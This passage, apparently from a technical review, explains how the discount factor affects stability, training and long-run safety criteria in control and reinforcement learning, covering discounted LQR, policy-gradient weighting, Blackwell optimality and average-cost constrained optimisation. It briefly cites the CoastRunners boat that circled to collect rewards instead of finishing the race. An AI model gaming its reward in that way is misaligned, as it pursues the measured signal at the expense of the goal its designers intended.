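V(x′) = (V(x) − cost of this step) / γ

so V falls from one step to the next exactly when the current step costs more than (1 − γ)V(x). If V always falls, the deviation must shrink. At γ = 0.2 in the example, a step costs 1.38x² and (1 − γ)V(x) is 1.79x², so V rises.

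This test can be far too strict when there are several state variables, because V may rise for a while even though the system eventually settles. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables. The controlled system is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, but the test certifies stability only for γ of at least 0.97. The paper's new condition, which also accounts for how strongly the corrections affect the system, certifies stability for γ of at least 0.30. The paper also gives an exact condition, which adds a suitable quadratic term to V.

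The same system is stable without control, so when γ is between 0.02 and 0.12, the "optimal" controller makes it unstable. Below 0.02, the controller does too little to destabilize it. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore makes the system unstable, much as raising γ can make a policy choose a harmful branch that it previously avoided.

When the optimal gain does not stabilise the system, de Brusse and colleagues search for a nearby gain that does. In their example, this method raised the discounted cost by less than 0.1 per cent, while another of their methods, which minimises an upper bound on the cost, raised it by up to 30 per cent. Both methods require the dynamics to be linear and known.

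Random disturbances keep pushing a system away from its target, so they require a different notion of stability. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) studies recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to a region around the target. The paper proves a form of recurrence for general nonlinear systems, with γ as the parameter to adjust. The proof assumes, roughly, that some controller can limit the total cost and that a system far from its target can't keep incurring low costs.

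### Raising γ in stages

The weakness of a low γ can also be useful for finding a stabilising controller. Standard policy-gradient methods for the LQR improve a controller in small steps, but they need a starting controller with a finite cost. Without discounting, that means one that already stabilises the system. With a low enough γ, even doing nothing has a finite cost. Perdomo and colleagues therefore start there and raise γ step by step, a method they call discount annealing:

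1. Choose γ low enough that the gain K = 0 has a finite discounted cost.
2. Improve the gain until it is nearly optimal for that γ.
3. Raise γ until the cost of the current gain is between 2.5 and 8 times what it was.
4. Repeat from step 2 until γ reaches 1.

For x′ = 2x + u, the starting γ must be below 0.25. At γ = 0.2 the best gain is 0.62, which has a finite cost for any γ up to 0.52. The rule in step 3 allows a new γ between 0.39 and 0.48. At γ = 0.45 the best gain is 1.21, which stabilises the real system, so the next γ can be 1, where the best gain is 1.62.

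The method needs a simulator but not the equations inside it. For linear systems, Perdomo and colleagues prove that it finds a stabilising controller using a number of simulations that is at most polynomial in the relevant properties of the system. For smooth nonlinear systems, they prove stability only near the target. In simulations that included balancing a pole on a cart, the controllers were competitive with those from H-infinity synthesis, an established method for designing controllers that tolerate disturbances and modelling errors.

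Two later papers extend the method. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) uses it to find one controller that stabilises many sampled versions of a system, which helps when the designer is unsure of the true parameters. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (Toso, Ye and Anderson, 2025) reduces the amount of data the method needs by first estimating the directions in which the system is unstable and then learning corrections only for those.

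The amount of data required normally grows with the square of the number of state variables. With Toso and colleagues' method, it grows with the square of the number of unstable directions instead. For a system with 100 state variables and two unstable directions, this reduces the squared factor from 10,000 to 4, leaving aside constants and logarithmic terms. Finding the unstable directions is difficult when one is barely unstable. The method also requires starting the system from a separate chosen state for each variable, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a real machine.

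### Discounting when the model is wrong

Model predictive control uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again from the new state. Zanon and colleagues use it to build stability into the policy. They allow only planners whose costs and constraints guarantee stability, and choose the one with the lowest discounted cost. If the discounted optimum is stable and the planner is flexible enough to represent it, the method finds that optimum. Otherwise it finds the best stabilising policy. The basic guarantee assumes an exact model. A robust version allows bounded errors, but guarantees only that the system settles into a region around the target.

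When the model is inexact, some discounting may improve stability. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) derives a guarantee that starts with a margin of 1 and subtracts losses for model error, discounting and planning only N steps ahead. The system is stable if the remaining margin is positive. The loss for discounting is B(1 − γ), where B measures the cost of bringing the system back to its target.

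They apply the result to a pendulum that the controller has to balance upright, for which B is about 9.6. At γ = 0.95, discounting uses 0.481 of the margin. Even so, the guarantee holds for a larger model error than at γ = 1, because errors can compound along the planned path and discounting shrinks the later ones. The main error term grows by about 1.9 per cent with each extra planning step at γ = 1, but shrinks by about 0.7 per cent at γ = 0.95.

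The benefit is limited because the theorem guarantees nothing below γ ≈ 0.896, where the loss from discounting alone uses up the margin. This is consistent with the LQR example, where heavy discounting destroys stability even with a perfect model.

The pendulum result compares theoretical guarantees rather than observed failures. Moldenhauer and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be quite conservative, so the real pendulum could tolerate much larger errors at either value of γ. The model error they consider comes from solving the pendulum's equations numerically and is tiny, about 1.5 parts in a million of the combined size of the state and the correction. For this error, the theorem guarantees stability whenever the controller plans at least 45 steps ahead. A model learned from data could easily have far larger errors, including errors at the target itself, which the theorem assumes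 do not occur.

### What carries over to learned policies

A policy can have a finite discounted cost and still be unstable, whether or not the dynamics are linear and however the policy was found. The discounted total is finite if the expected cost grows by a constant factor below 1/γ per step. At γ = 0.99, a cost that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5 per cent per step has a discounted total of 198, only about twice that of a constant cost of 1. After 1,000 steps, the cost per step has reached 147. A low discounted score is therefore not enough to show that a learned policy is stable, but running the policy for much longer than the effective horizon may reveal the growth.

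The exact results are harder to transfer. The threshold of 1/3 holds for one system and one choice of costs. The proofs for discount annealing cover proportional corrections, not neural-network policies, and they apply away from the target only if the dynamics are linear.

Learning the value function is also difficult because the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. It has a single bounded solution when step costs are bounded, but x² has no upper limit. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, the equation for an undiscounted linear system with n state variables has at least (2n)!/(n!)² solutions, only one of which gives a stable system. This minimum is 2 for one variable and 184,756 for ten. For x′ = 2x + u at γ = 1, the two solutions are 4.24x² and −0.24x². The negative solution satisfies the equation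 exactly, although it can't be a true total because no step has a negative cost. A controller based on it makes the deviation grow by a factor of 2.62 per step.

You and colleagues find that learning methods that only try to satisfy the Bellman equation can settle on such unstable solutions. They address this with a neural network that can represent only positive values, which rules out the false solution in this example. This doesn't help if the discount factor is too low. At γ = 0.2 the solutions are 2.24x² and −2.24x², and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.38 per step under the positive solution and 3.62 under the negative one.

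## The discount factor as a training setting

Stability is a reason to keep γ close to 1, but engineers often train with a lower γ than the one they care about. The resulting policy can be better than one trained with the higher γ, even when both are scored with the higher γ.

### Why a lower γ can train a better policy

A learning system usually estimates a policy's total reward by running the policy and adding up the rewards, which are affected by chance at every step. If each step's reward varies independently with a variance of 1, the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of 31.6. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total has a standard deviation of 7.1, so the system needs far fewer runs to tell two policies apart. Repeated Bellman updates also converge faster when γ is lower, as value iteration did for the pump.

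Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested the effect on simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the total reward that will follow. The score was the undiscounted return over at most 1,000 steps, so in theory the critic should have used γ = 1. Of the five values of γ tested, from 0.95 to 1, the best was always below 1.

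Noise explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues also gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should have made its training targets less noisy. The extra samples had roughly the expected effect at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they made performance much worse on four of six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that totals over a long horizon are harder for a network to represent, so the critic generalises poorly to states it hasn't trained on.

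A short horizon can also prevent overfitting to chance patterns in a small dataset. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that estimates from data where each action leads, then plans as if the estimates were exact. With the rewards fixed, γ limits how many policies could be optimal. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal (assuming no ties). With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. A planner with fewer candidates has fewer chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the data.

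They also bound the loss from planning with the wrong model and a shorter horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to

loss ≤ (H − h) + 2h²ε

where H is the effective horizon used for scoring, h is the one used for planning, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. A longer planning horizon reduces H − h but magnifies the sampling error. If ε is held fixed while h varies, the best h is 1/(4ε), so four times as much data doubles it.

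The bound is too pessimistic for choosing γ. For ten states and two actions, at 95 per cent confidence, it gives a horizon of about 48 steps only after 250,000 observations of every action in every state. In the experiments, the planner had between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps each, for which the bound would give γ = 0. The best planning γ, averaged over 1,000 random problems, was between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose with the amount of data but stayed far below the 0.99 used for scoring. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data, gave losses close to those of the best fixed γ at each dataset size.

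### Discounting as a penalty on large estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact equivalence for temporal-difference learning. This method moves each value estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lowering the discount factor from γ_e to γ produces the same sequence of estimates as keeping γ_e and adding a penalty of λV² on each estimate V, where

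λ = (γ_e − γ) / (2γ)

as long as the rewards are also multiplied by γ_e/γ and the step size by γ/γ_e. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives λ = 0.05. A state that pays 1 at every step forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, but with the penalty and the rescaled reward the estimate settles at 10, exactly its value at γ = 0.9. Statisticians use similar penalties to stop a model from fitting noise.

In tests on simulated robots, again scored on undiscounted return, values of γ around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the starting state influenced the system's later states for a long time.

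The need for even coverage turned out to be a serious limitation. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that planning with a lower γ gives the same best policy as mixing every action's estimated outcomes with one fixed distribution, which is like adding imaginary observations to the data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 in effect adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 1,000 observations gets 100 imaginary ones and an action with ten gets one. The correction is equally strong for both actions, although it should be stronger where data is scarce. A lower γ is therefore poor protection against misjudging a hazardous action that the system has rarely tried. The paper proposes setting the strength of the correction separately for each state and action.

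Other work studies how far ahead a learner should plan. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon lengthens when the learner has better prior knowledge of the model. When the model is accurate, a short horizon doesn't help by preventing overfitting. For this case, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) looks for features of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) varies the number of steps a planner simulates, without retraining the model. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. With 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than with the standard six.

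Sometimes a conventional γ is too low. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained systems to adjust the population size of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. Episode lengths varied greatly, and a conventional γ consistently reduced performance. Setting γ = 1 solved the problem for a method that learns action values, but PPO then had high variance.

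### Training on one total and scoring another

Good results with a lower γ don't mean that the discounted and undiscounted totals agree. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states, A and B, and an exit. In A, the system can stay or move to B, and either choice earns −1. In B, it can return to A for a reward of γ or exit for −1.

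One lap from A to B and back has a discounted return of −1 + γ². Repeating it forever gives (−1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²), which is −1 for every γ below 1. Leaving by the shortest route gives −1 − γ, which is worse, so the optimal discounted policy circles forever. Without discounting, leaving loses 2 and each lap loses 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, 200 laps lose as much as leaving does, and further laps add to the loss without limit.

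The repair is to assign a value to the exit itself. With a terminal value of 2/γ, leaving from B is worth −1 + γ(2/γ) = 1, and leaving from A is worth −1 + γ. At γ = 0.99 the returns from A are:

| Policy | Undiscounted total | Discounted, exit worth 0 | Discounted, exit worth 2/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | No lower limit | −100 | −100 |
| Circle between A and B | No lower limit | −1 | −1 |
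| Leave through B | −2 | −1.99 | −0.01 |

Any terminal value above 1/γ would be enough here. Yin and colleagues use the example to argue that raising γ can fail to close the gap, but the reward for returning to A equals γ, so raising γ also changes the problem. If that reward is fixed at 0.99, leaving becomes optimal once γ exceeds about 0.9967, much as the robot on the line goes to its goal when γ is high enough.

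In larger problems, the terminal value may have to be very large. If all rewards are negative and span one unit, and actions have certain outcomes, a terminal value of γ^(−(N−1))/(1 − γ) is sufficient for a problem with N states. At γ = 0.99, this is about 270 for 100 states and 2.3 million for 1,000. The formula is nearly the same as the one for the earlier failure penalty, with the number of states in place of the time to failure. Even with this terminal value, the theorem guarantees only that the discounted optimum isn't the worst policy by undiscounted total. If every step before the exit has the same negative reward, the usual terminal value of zero gives the right ranking.

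The repair also gives the same bonus for every ending. If wrecking a machine ends the episode, the policy earns the bonus for the wreck too, unless the designer gives bad endings a separate cost. Yin and colleagues propose another method for practical training, which adjusts the rewards in recorded trajectories until trajectories with higher undiscounted totals also have higher discounted totals.

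### The missing weight in policy gradients

Most policy-gradient algorithms add a further mismatch. The discounted objective J has the gradient

∇J = E[ Σ γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where Q is the discounted return that follows an action, counted from the moment of the action, and ∇ log π is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the action more likely. Common implementations keep the discounting inside Q but leave out the factor γ^t. With that factor, a decision at step 500 would count for only 0.7 per cent as much as the first decision at γ = 0.99, and the system would learn little from the later part of an episode.

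Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the policy enters a second state with probability p and there collects a reward of 1 with probability q. The update's component is γq for p and p for q. If these were the slopes of an objective, raising p from almost 0 to almost 1 and then doing the same with q would increase the objective by about 1, but raising q first would increase it by only about γ. Both orders end at the same policy, so no objective can have these slopes. Restoring the factor γ^t changes the component for q to γp, and the increase is then about γ in either order.

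An update that isn't a gradient can still work, but Nota and Thomas also describe a case where this one leads to the worst possible policy. The policy has a single parameter, so its action probabilities are the same in every state. Always taking action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100, while always taking action 2 earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, the update uses only immediate rewards. Action 1 is ahead by 2 in the first state and behind by 4 in the second, and because the update gives both states full weight, training moves towards action 2. The final policy earns an undiscounted total of −99 and a first reward of −1, so it is the worst by either measure. With the correct weights, only the first state would count at γ = 0, and training would move towards action 1.

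Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library left out the explicit weighting, and only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also notes that researchers have often mistaken the shortened update for the true gradient. The theorem covers updates summed over whole episodes under the current policy. Within each round, PPO improves a temporary objective built from a fixed batch of data, so the theorem doesn't rule out that PPO follows a real gradient during that round.

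Zhang and colleagues argue that the shortened update helps because late transitions teach the network useful features. When they reversed the sign of the reward partway through each episode, so that late experience differed from early experience, the correctly weighted update did better.

In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the shortened update still reaches the optimal return when the policy has separate parameters for each state and every state can be a starting state. It may converge faster or slower than the exact update. The worst-case example is consistent with this result because all its states share one parameter. States also share parameters in a neural network. For more general policies, Wang and colleagues show that the difference between the two update directions shrinks at least in proportion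 to 1 − γ.

Leaving out γ^t also changes how much weight late harm gets in training. Suppose an action at step 680 causes harm ten steps later. At γ = 0.99, the discounted objective gives that harm a weight of about 0.001, but the shortened update gives it 0.90, the same as if the action came at step 0. Harm that comes 690 steps after its cause still has a weight of only 0.001. The usual algorithms therefore give more weight to harm late in an episode than the discounted formula does, but they discount just as heavily for long delays between an action and its harm.

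### The objective in continuing tasks

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection about tasks that never end. An optimal discounted policy is usually defined as one that has the best value from every state. Such a policy exists if the system can choose its action separately in each state. But a neural network usually can't represent every policy. Among those it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, in which case the definition doesn't determine which is best.

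Suppose a pump alternates between 50 weeks of thin solvent and 50 weeks of thick solvent, and its controller can't represent a rule that treats the two differently. Schedule X spills 1 litre a week with thin solvent and 4 with thick. Schedule Y always spills 2. At γ = 0.9, the discounted spill from the start of a thin period is 10.2 litres for X and 20 for Y. From the start of a thick period, it is 39.8 for X and 20 for Y, so neither schedule is better from both starting points.

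Fixing the probability of starting in each state, and averaging the discounted values with those probabilities as weights, gives every policy a single score, so any two policies can be compared. This answers the claim that discounted control has no objective. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both define their objective this way, and the cost functional J has the same form.

Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that it gives too much importance to the early part of a system's life. In the pump example, if the factory opens with thin solvent, the objective ranks X above Y, even though X spills 2.5 litres a week in the long run and Y spills 2. The optimisation problem is well defined, but its answer depends on an opening period that soon becomes irrelevant. Giving weight to the starting states makes sense for a game or conversation that starts afresh each time, but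 generally not for a pump that runs indefinitely.

Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there. The average discounted value is then the long-run average per step divided by 1 − γ, so γ no longer affects the ranking. X scores 25 and Y scores 20 at γ = 0.9, and Y is better at every other γ too. Optimising this score is equivalent to optimising average cost, for which dedicated algorithms exist. Raising γ also works for the pump, because schedule Y is better from every state when γ is above about 0.986. This threshold depends on how long the solvent periods last, which a designer may not know in advance.

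### What a reported γ reveals

A reported γ mainly describes training incentives. A system trained at γ = 0.99 has had almost no direct incentive to avoid outcomes that come 1,000 steps after the action that causes them. If it does avoid them, that is probably because they have earlier warning signs that carry their own costs, or because a habit learned from short-term consequences also happens to prevent them.

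Behaviour can stay good for much longer than the effective horizon, because good habits are often rewarded in the short term at every step. A walking robot trained at γ = 0.99 can stay upright for 1,000 steps because at every step a fall would soon reduce its reward. A high γ doesn't guarantee good behaviour later on. Even at γ = 1, the objective gives no separate weight to harm that occurs after a chatbot's last token.

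The discount factor γ does not show what the designers value. They may have lowered it because data was scarce, and a later version with a higher γ may just have had more data. To interpret γ, readers also need to know whether it applies to the planner, the critic or the official score, whether the update includes γ^t, and what value the system assigns to the end of an episode. PPO usually has a second parameter, λ, that also shortens the horizon. If γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.95, a common choice, the weight on later prediction errors shrinks by about 6 per cent per step instead of 1 per cent.

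## Undiscounted and long-run criteria

A designer who wants harm to count equally whenever it happens can set γ to 1 if the task is certain to end. For a pump that runs forever, the undiscounted total spill is infinite under both policies, so the designer needs another way to compare them.

### Blackwell optimality

A designer can avoid fixing γ by asking which policy is best as γ approaches 1. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold below 1 up to 1. "Always service" qualifies because servicing the pump is best at every γ above 0.5.

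David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline the argument in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy's discounted total from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the totals of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are also only finitely many deterministic policies, their ranking stays the same once γ passes the last of these values below 1.

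To find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem, the designer needs to know how high γ has to be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest value above which every optimal discounted policy is Blackwell-optimal. Earlier papers often confused it with the point from which one Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, which can be lower. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 immediately, option B gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, and option C gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. B beats A only for γ between 1/4 and 1/2. C never beats A but equals it at γ = 3/4. A is therefore optimal from 1/2 upwards, but the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, because a solver run at that value could return C, whose undiscounted total is 0.89 compared with 1 for A.

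The last value of γ at which the optimal policy changes can be arbitrarily close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of chosen values of γ, some problem with two policies has an optimal policy that changes at exactly those values. Six states are enough for changes at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. A policy can therefore be optimal at every one of several high values of γ that are tested and still not be Blackwell-optimal.

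### A bound on the Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the Blackwell discount factor is always below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n r m^(2n) 4^n

Here n is the number of states, m is a common denominator for all the rewards and transition probabilities, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring sign. The number of actions and the way the states are connected don't matter. The proof turns each crossing into a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients that also has a root at γ = 1, and a known theorem limits how close two different roots can be.

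The pump has three states, whole-number costs of at most 2 and no randomness, so n = 3, m = 1 and r = 2. The bound gives η ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, or an effective horizon of about 750 million billion weeks. The true threshold is 0.5. Double-precision arithmetic can't represent the recommended γ, because it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1. If one transition had a 1 per cent chance of going differently, m would rise to 100 and r to 200, and η would fall to about 10⁻⁸⁸.

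The result is still useful in theory. The number of digits needed to write η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so a linear program solved with enough digits finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Petrik extend the bound to some problems where the designer knows only a range for each transition probability and plans for the worst case. They expect tighter bounds to be possible for particular problems. But a system that learns from experience can't use a horizon of 10¹⁷ steps, and it usually doesn't know the number of states or the exact probabilities either.

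### Distracting long horizons

A simple family of problems shows why no γ works everywhere. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, calls them "distracting long horizon" problems. An agent can stay where it is and earn a small reward ε at every step, or walk for H steps without pay to a place that pays 1 per step forever. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1 − γ), so the discounted optimum is to stay whenever

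ε > γ^H

For ε = 0.01, the agent sets off only if γ exceeds 0.63 for H = 10, 0.955 for H = 100, and 0.9954 for H = 1,000.

Subtracting every reward from 1 turns this into a problem of minimizing harm. Staying then costs 0.99 per step forever, while the walk costs 1 per step for H steps and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the optimal policy refuses any walk of 459 steps or more, accepting endless harm to avoid an extra 0.01 per step during the walk.

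A designer who knows the distance, the small reward and the large reward can calculate a sufficient γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of the three isn't enough. For any γ the designer picks, some value of the unknown quantity would make the optimal policy stay put and earn less in the long run.

Even a sufficient γ can fail if the solution is only approximate. Denis tested a learning algorithm with a proven error bound on a problem where the threshold was about 0.84725. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold and a permitted error of 0.05, all five runs ended with the policy that takes the small reward, after about 26 billion samples each. The values of the two policies differed by only about 0.0005. With γ = 0.85 and a permitted error of 0.1, all five runs found the better policy, but they needed about 100 billion samples. The permitted error was still about 40 times the difference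 between the policies' values at that γ, so the error bound alone didn't guarantee this result.

Denis suggests that a low γ could also explain a failure in the video game CoastRunners, where a boat that OpenAI trained circled to collect rewards instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had blamed the reward function. Denis's explanation works only if winning is worth more than circling in the long run. If finishing only stops the rewards, raising γ makes circling more attractive.

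### Average cost

The *average cost* of a policy is its long-run cost per step:

C(π) = lim (1/T) E[ c(s_0, a_0) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ] as T grows without limit

It is closely related to the discounted total. Multiplying J(π) by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the step costs, because the weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, these weights spread over more and more steps, any fixed opening period loses its share, and (1 − γ)J(π) tends to C(π). For the pump:

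| Policy | (1 − γ)J at γ = 0.9 | (1 − γ)J at γ = 0.99 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always service | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| Always run on | 0.947 | 0.995 | 1 |

The average removes γ from the problem, which is why Naik and colleagues recommend it for tasks that never end. It also counts permanent harm in full, however late the harm begins. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) constrains the limit superior of the average cost as T grows, which covers policies whose average never settles. With a limit of 0.75 litres a week, the best pump policy again chooses running on and servicing equally often, and the designer doesn't have to convert the limit for any horizon.

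The long-run average cost can also jump after a tiny change in the policy. Suppose a machine causes no harm until it breaks, and one unit of harm per step forever afterwards. If a policy breaks it with probability δ at each step, the average cost is 1 for every δ above zero, even one in a billion, and 0 when δ is zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient-based training inefficient. The average also gives the same score to a policy that breaks the machine tomorrow and one that is likely to keep it working for a million years before it breaks.

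### Average-Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization can't handle an average-cost limit by setting γ to 1, because its bound on overshooting the budget contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is then infinite. In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) therefore rebuild the method for averages as Average-Constrained Policy Optimization.

The main change is in the advantage of an action, which now uses the *bias* h(s). This is the total amount by which the costs that follow state s exceed the long-run average. The cost advantage is

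A(s, a) = c(s, a) − C(π) + E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Under "always service", the average is 0.5 litres a week and the bias is 0.25 when the pump is due, −0.25 when it is clean and 1.75 when it is leaking (averaging out the two-week cycle). Running on once therefore has a cost advantage of 0 − 0.5 + 1.75 − 0.25 = 1, which is the extra litre it spills. The calculation does not involve γ.

Each round otherwise follows CPO, with averages in place of discounted totals. If no nearby policy meets the limit, a recovery step lowers the cost first.

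Like CPO, ACPO uses the states the old policy visited to predict how the new one will perform, which is harder without discounting. For example, a system that switches between a safe state and a harmful one with probability 0.005 per step spends half its time in each. Suppose another action in the safe state leads straight to the harmful one. If the policy takes that action one time in a hundred, the share of time in the harmful state rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Agnihotri and colleagues bound such shifts by a number that depends on how quickly the effect of the system's past states fades. Their formula gives a maximum shift of 5 percentage points in this example, but the actual shift is 25, so the guarantee derived from it is not reliable as stated for systems that change slowly.

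The theory also assumes that the system can reach any state from any other under every policy. This assumption is reasonable for traffic or a walking robot, but it excludes irreversible damage, the harm for which a designer might most want a long-run criterion.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared ACPO with several other methods on simulated tasks. In Gather, a robot collects green balls and must limit how many red ones it picks up. In Circle, it earns reward for moving round a circle of limited size. In Grid, the policy controls the traffic lights of a small road network and should not keep any light red for more than five seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it controls some vehicles in merging traffic. They trained the discounted methods at γ = 0.999 and scored all methods on average reward over 1,000 steps, with five training runs each.

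In Gather with a simple point robot, ACPO's average reward was 52.5 per cent higher than CPO's and 36.1 per cent higher than that of PCPO, a close variant of CPO. With a four-legged robot, it was 41.1 and 61.5 per cent higher, respectively. ACPO stayed close to the cost limit in Gather but exceeded it more often in Grid and Bottleneck. Agnihotri and colleagues still rate it above the other methods there.

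The average criterion may not account for all of these gains. At γ = 0.999, the last of 1,000 steps still has 37 per cent of its full weight, so the discounted training objective wasn't very short-sighted for this test. ACPO also differs from CPO in its recovery step. ATRPO, another method in the comparison, also optimised average reward but used a fixed penalty for the constraint. On four tasks, it broke the limit and was among the methods with the lowest rewards. The way a method enforces the limit may therefore have mattered at least as much as the criterion.

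### When an enormous harm averages to zero

A policy that spills 1,000 litres in its first week and nothing afterwards has a long-run average of zero, the same as a policy that never spills. A limit on average cost therefore can't rule out a harm that happens only once, however large it is.

The bias separates these two policies. For γ close to 1, the discounted total can be written as

J(π) = C(π)/(1 − γ) + h(s_0) + terms that shrink to zero as γ approaches 1

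For a serviced pump at γ = 0.99, the two main terms give 50 + 0.25 = 50.25 litres, and the exact total is 50.2513. As γ approaches 1, the average dominates, but if two policies have the same average, the one with the lower bias is better. The policy with the early spill has a bias of 1,000, compared with zero for the harmless policy. Denis describes a hierarchy in which each further term breaks ties left by the earlier ones. A Blackwell-optimal policy is best at every level, so it never includes a pointless one-off disaster.

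This answers the objection only for policies with equal averages. A leak of one millilitre a week that never stops has a higher average than the 1,000-litre spill. It is also worse by Blackwell's standard, because its discounted total exceeds 1,000 litres once 1 − γ is below one in a million. But the leak would take a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, to release as much solvent as the spill, so anyone who expects the factory to close within a century should prefer the leak.

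Blackwell optimality also retains some preference for delay. A spill of 1,000 litres has a bias of 1,000 whether it happens now or in 20 years, but the later spill has a lower discounted total for every γ below 1. Delay therefore breaks the tie, although it can't compensate for even one extra litre. Whether delay should break ties is one of the moral problems of adding up costs over an infinite future.

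### Worst-step cost

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, asks whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. The matching criterion scores a trajectory by its worst step instead of its sum:

M(π) = max over t of c(s_t, a_t)

If actions have deterministic outcomes, the lowest achievable worst-step cost satisfies V(s) = min over a of max[c(s, a), V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. It stays finite without discounting if costs are bounded, and a collision at step 10,000 counts as much as one at step 1. The worst-step cost is 1 litre for "always service" and 2 litres for "always run on". It is also 2 litres for the coin-tossing controller, which is certain to run on eventually.

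Scoring a trajectory by its worst step ignores how often bad steps occur. A single leak of 2 litres counts as just as bad as a leak of 2 litres every fortnight, and worse than a leak of 1 litre every week forever. The criterion therefore suits limits that a system must never cross, such as a minimum distance between a drone and a wall, better than harm that accumulates.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of points that grid-based methods need grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids the grid by using a backup policy that steers the system towards a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Before an action, the method simulates the backup policy for a fixed time and uses the smallest safety margin along the path to check that the system stays safe throughout.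 It also checks that the path ends inside the small region. If both checks succeed, the system has a way to stay safe indefinitely, even though the simulation covers only a short time.

### Safe-arrival values

The same paper trains the backup policy with a value of β^N if the system reaches the safe region in N steps without failing first, and zero otherwise. Every safe arrival has a positive value for any β between 0 and 1, so discounting affects how the value ranks fast and slow arrivals but not whether they count as safe. With an ordinary discounted penalty, however, the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour depends on γ.

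The separation is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose one route reaches the region in 10 steps but fails 5 per cent of the time, while another always arrives in 50 steps. At β = 0.99, the risky route has the higher expected value, 0.86 against 0.61. Slow arrivals are also hard to learn, because an arrival after 1,000 steps has a value of 0.00004, which a neural network can easily fail to distinguish from zero. A system that circles safely forever has the same value as one that crashes, since neither arrives.

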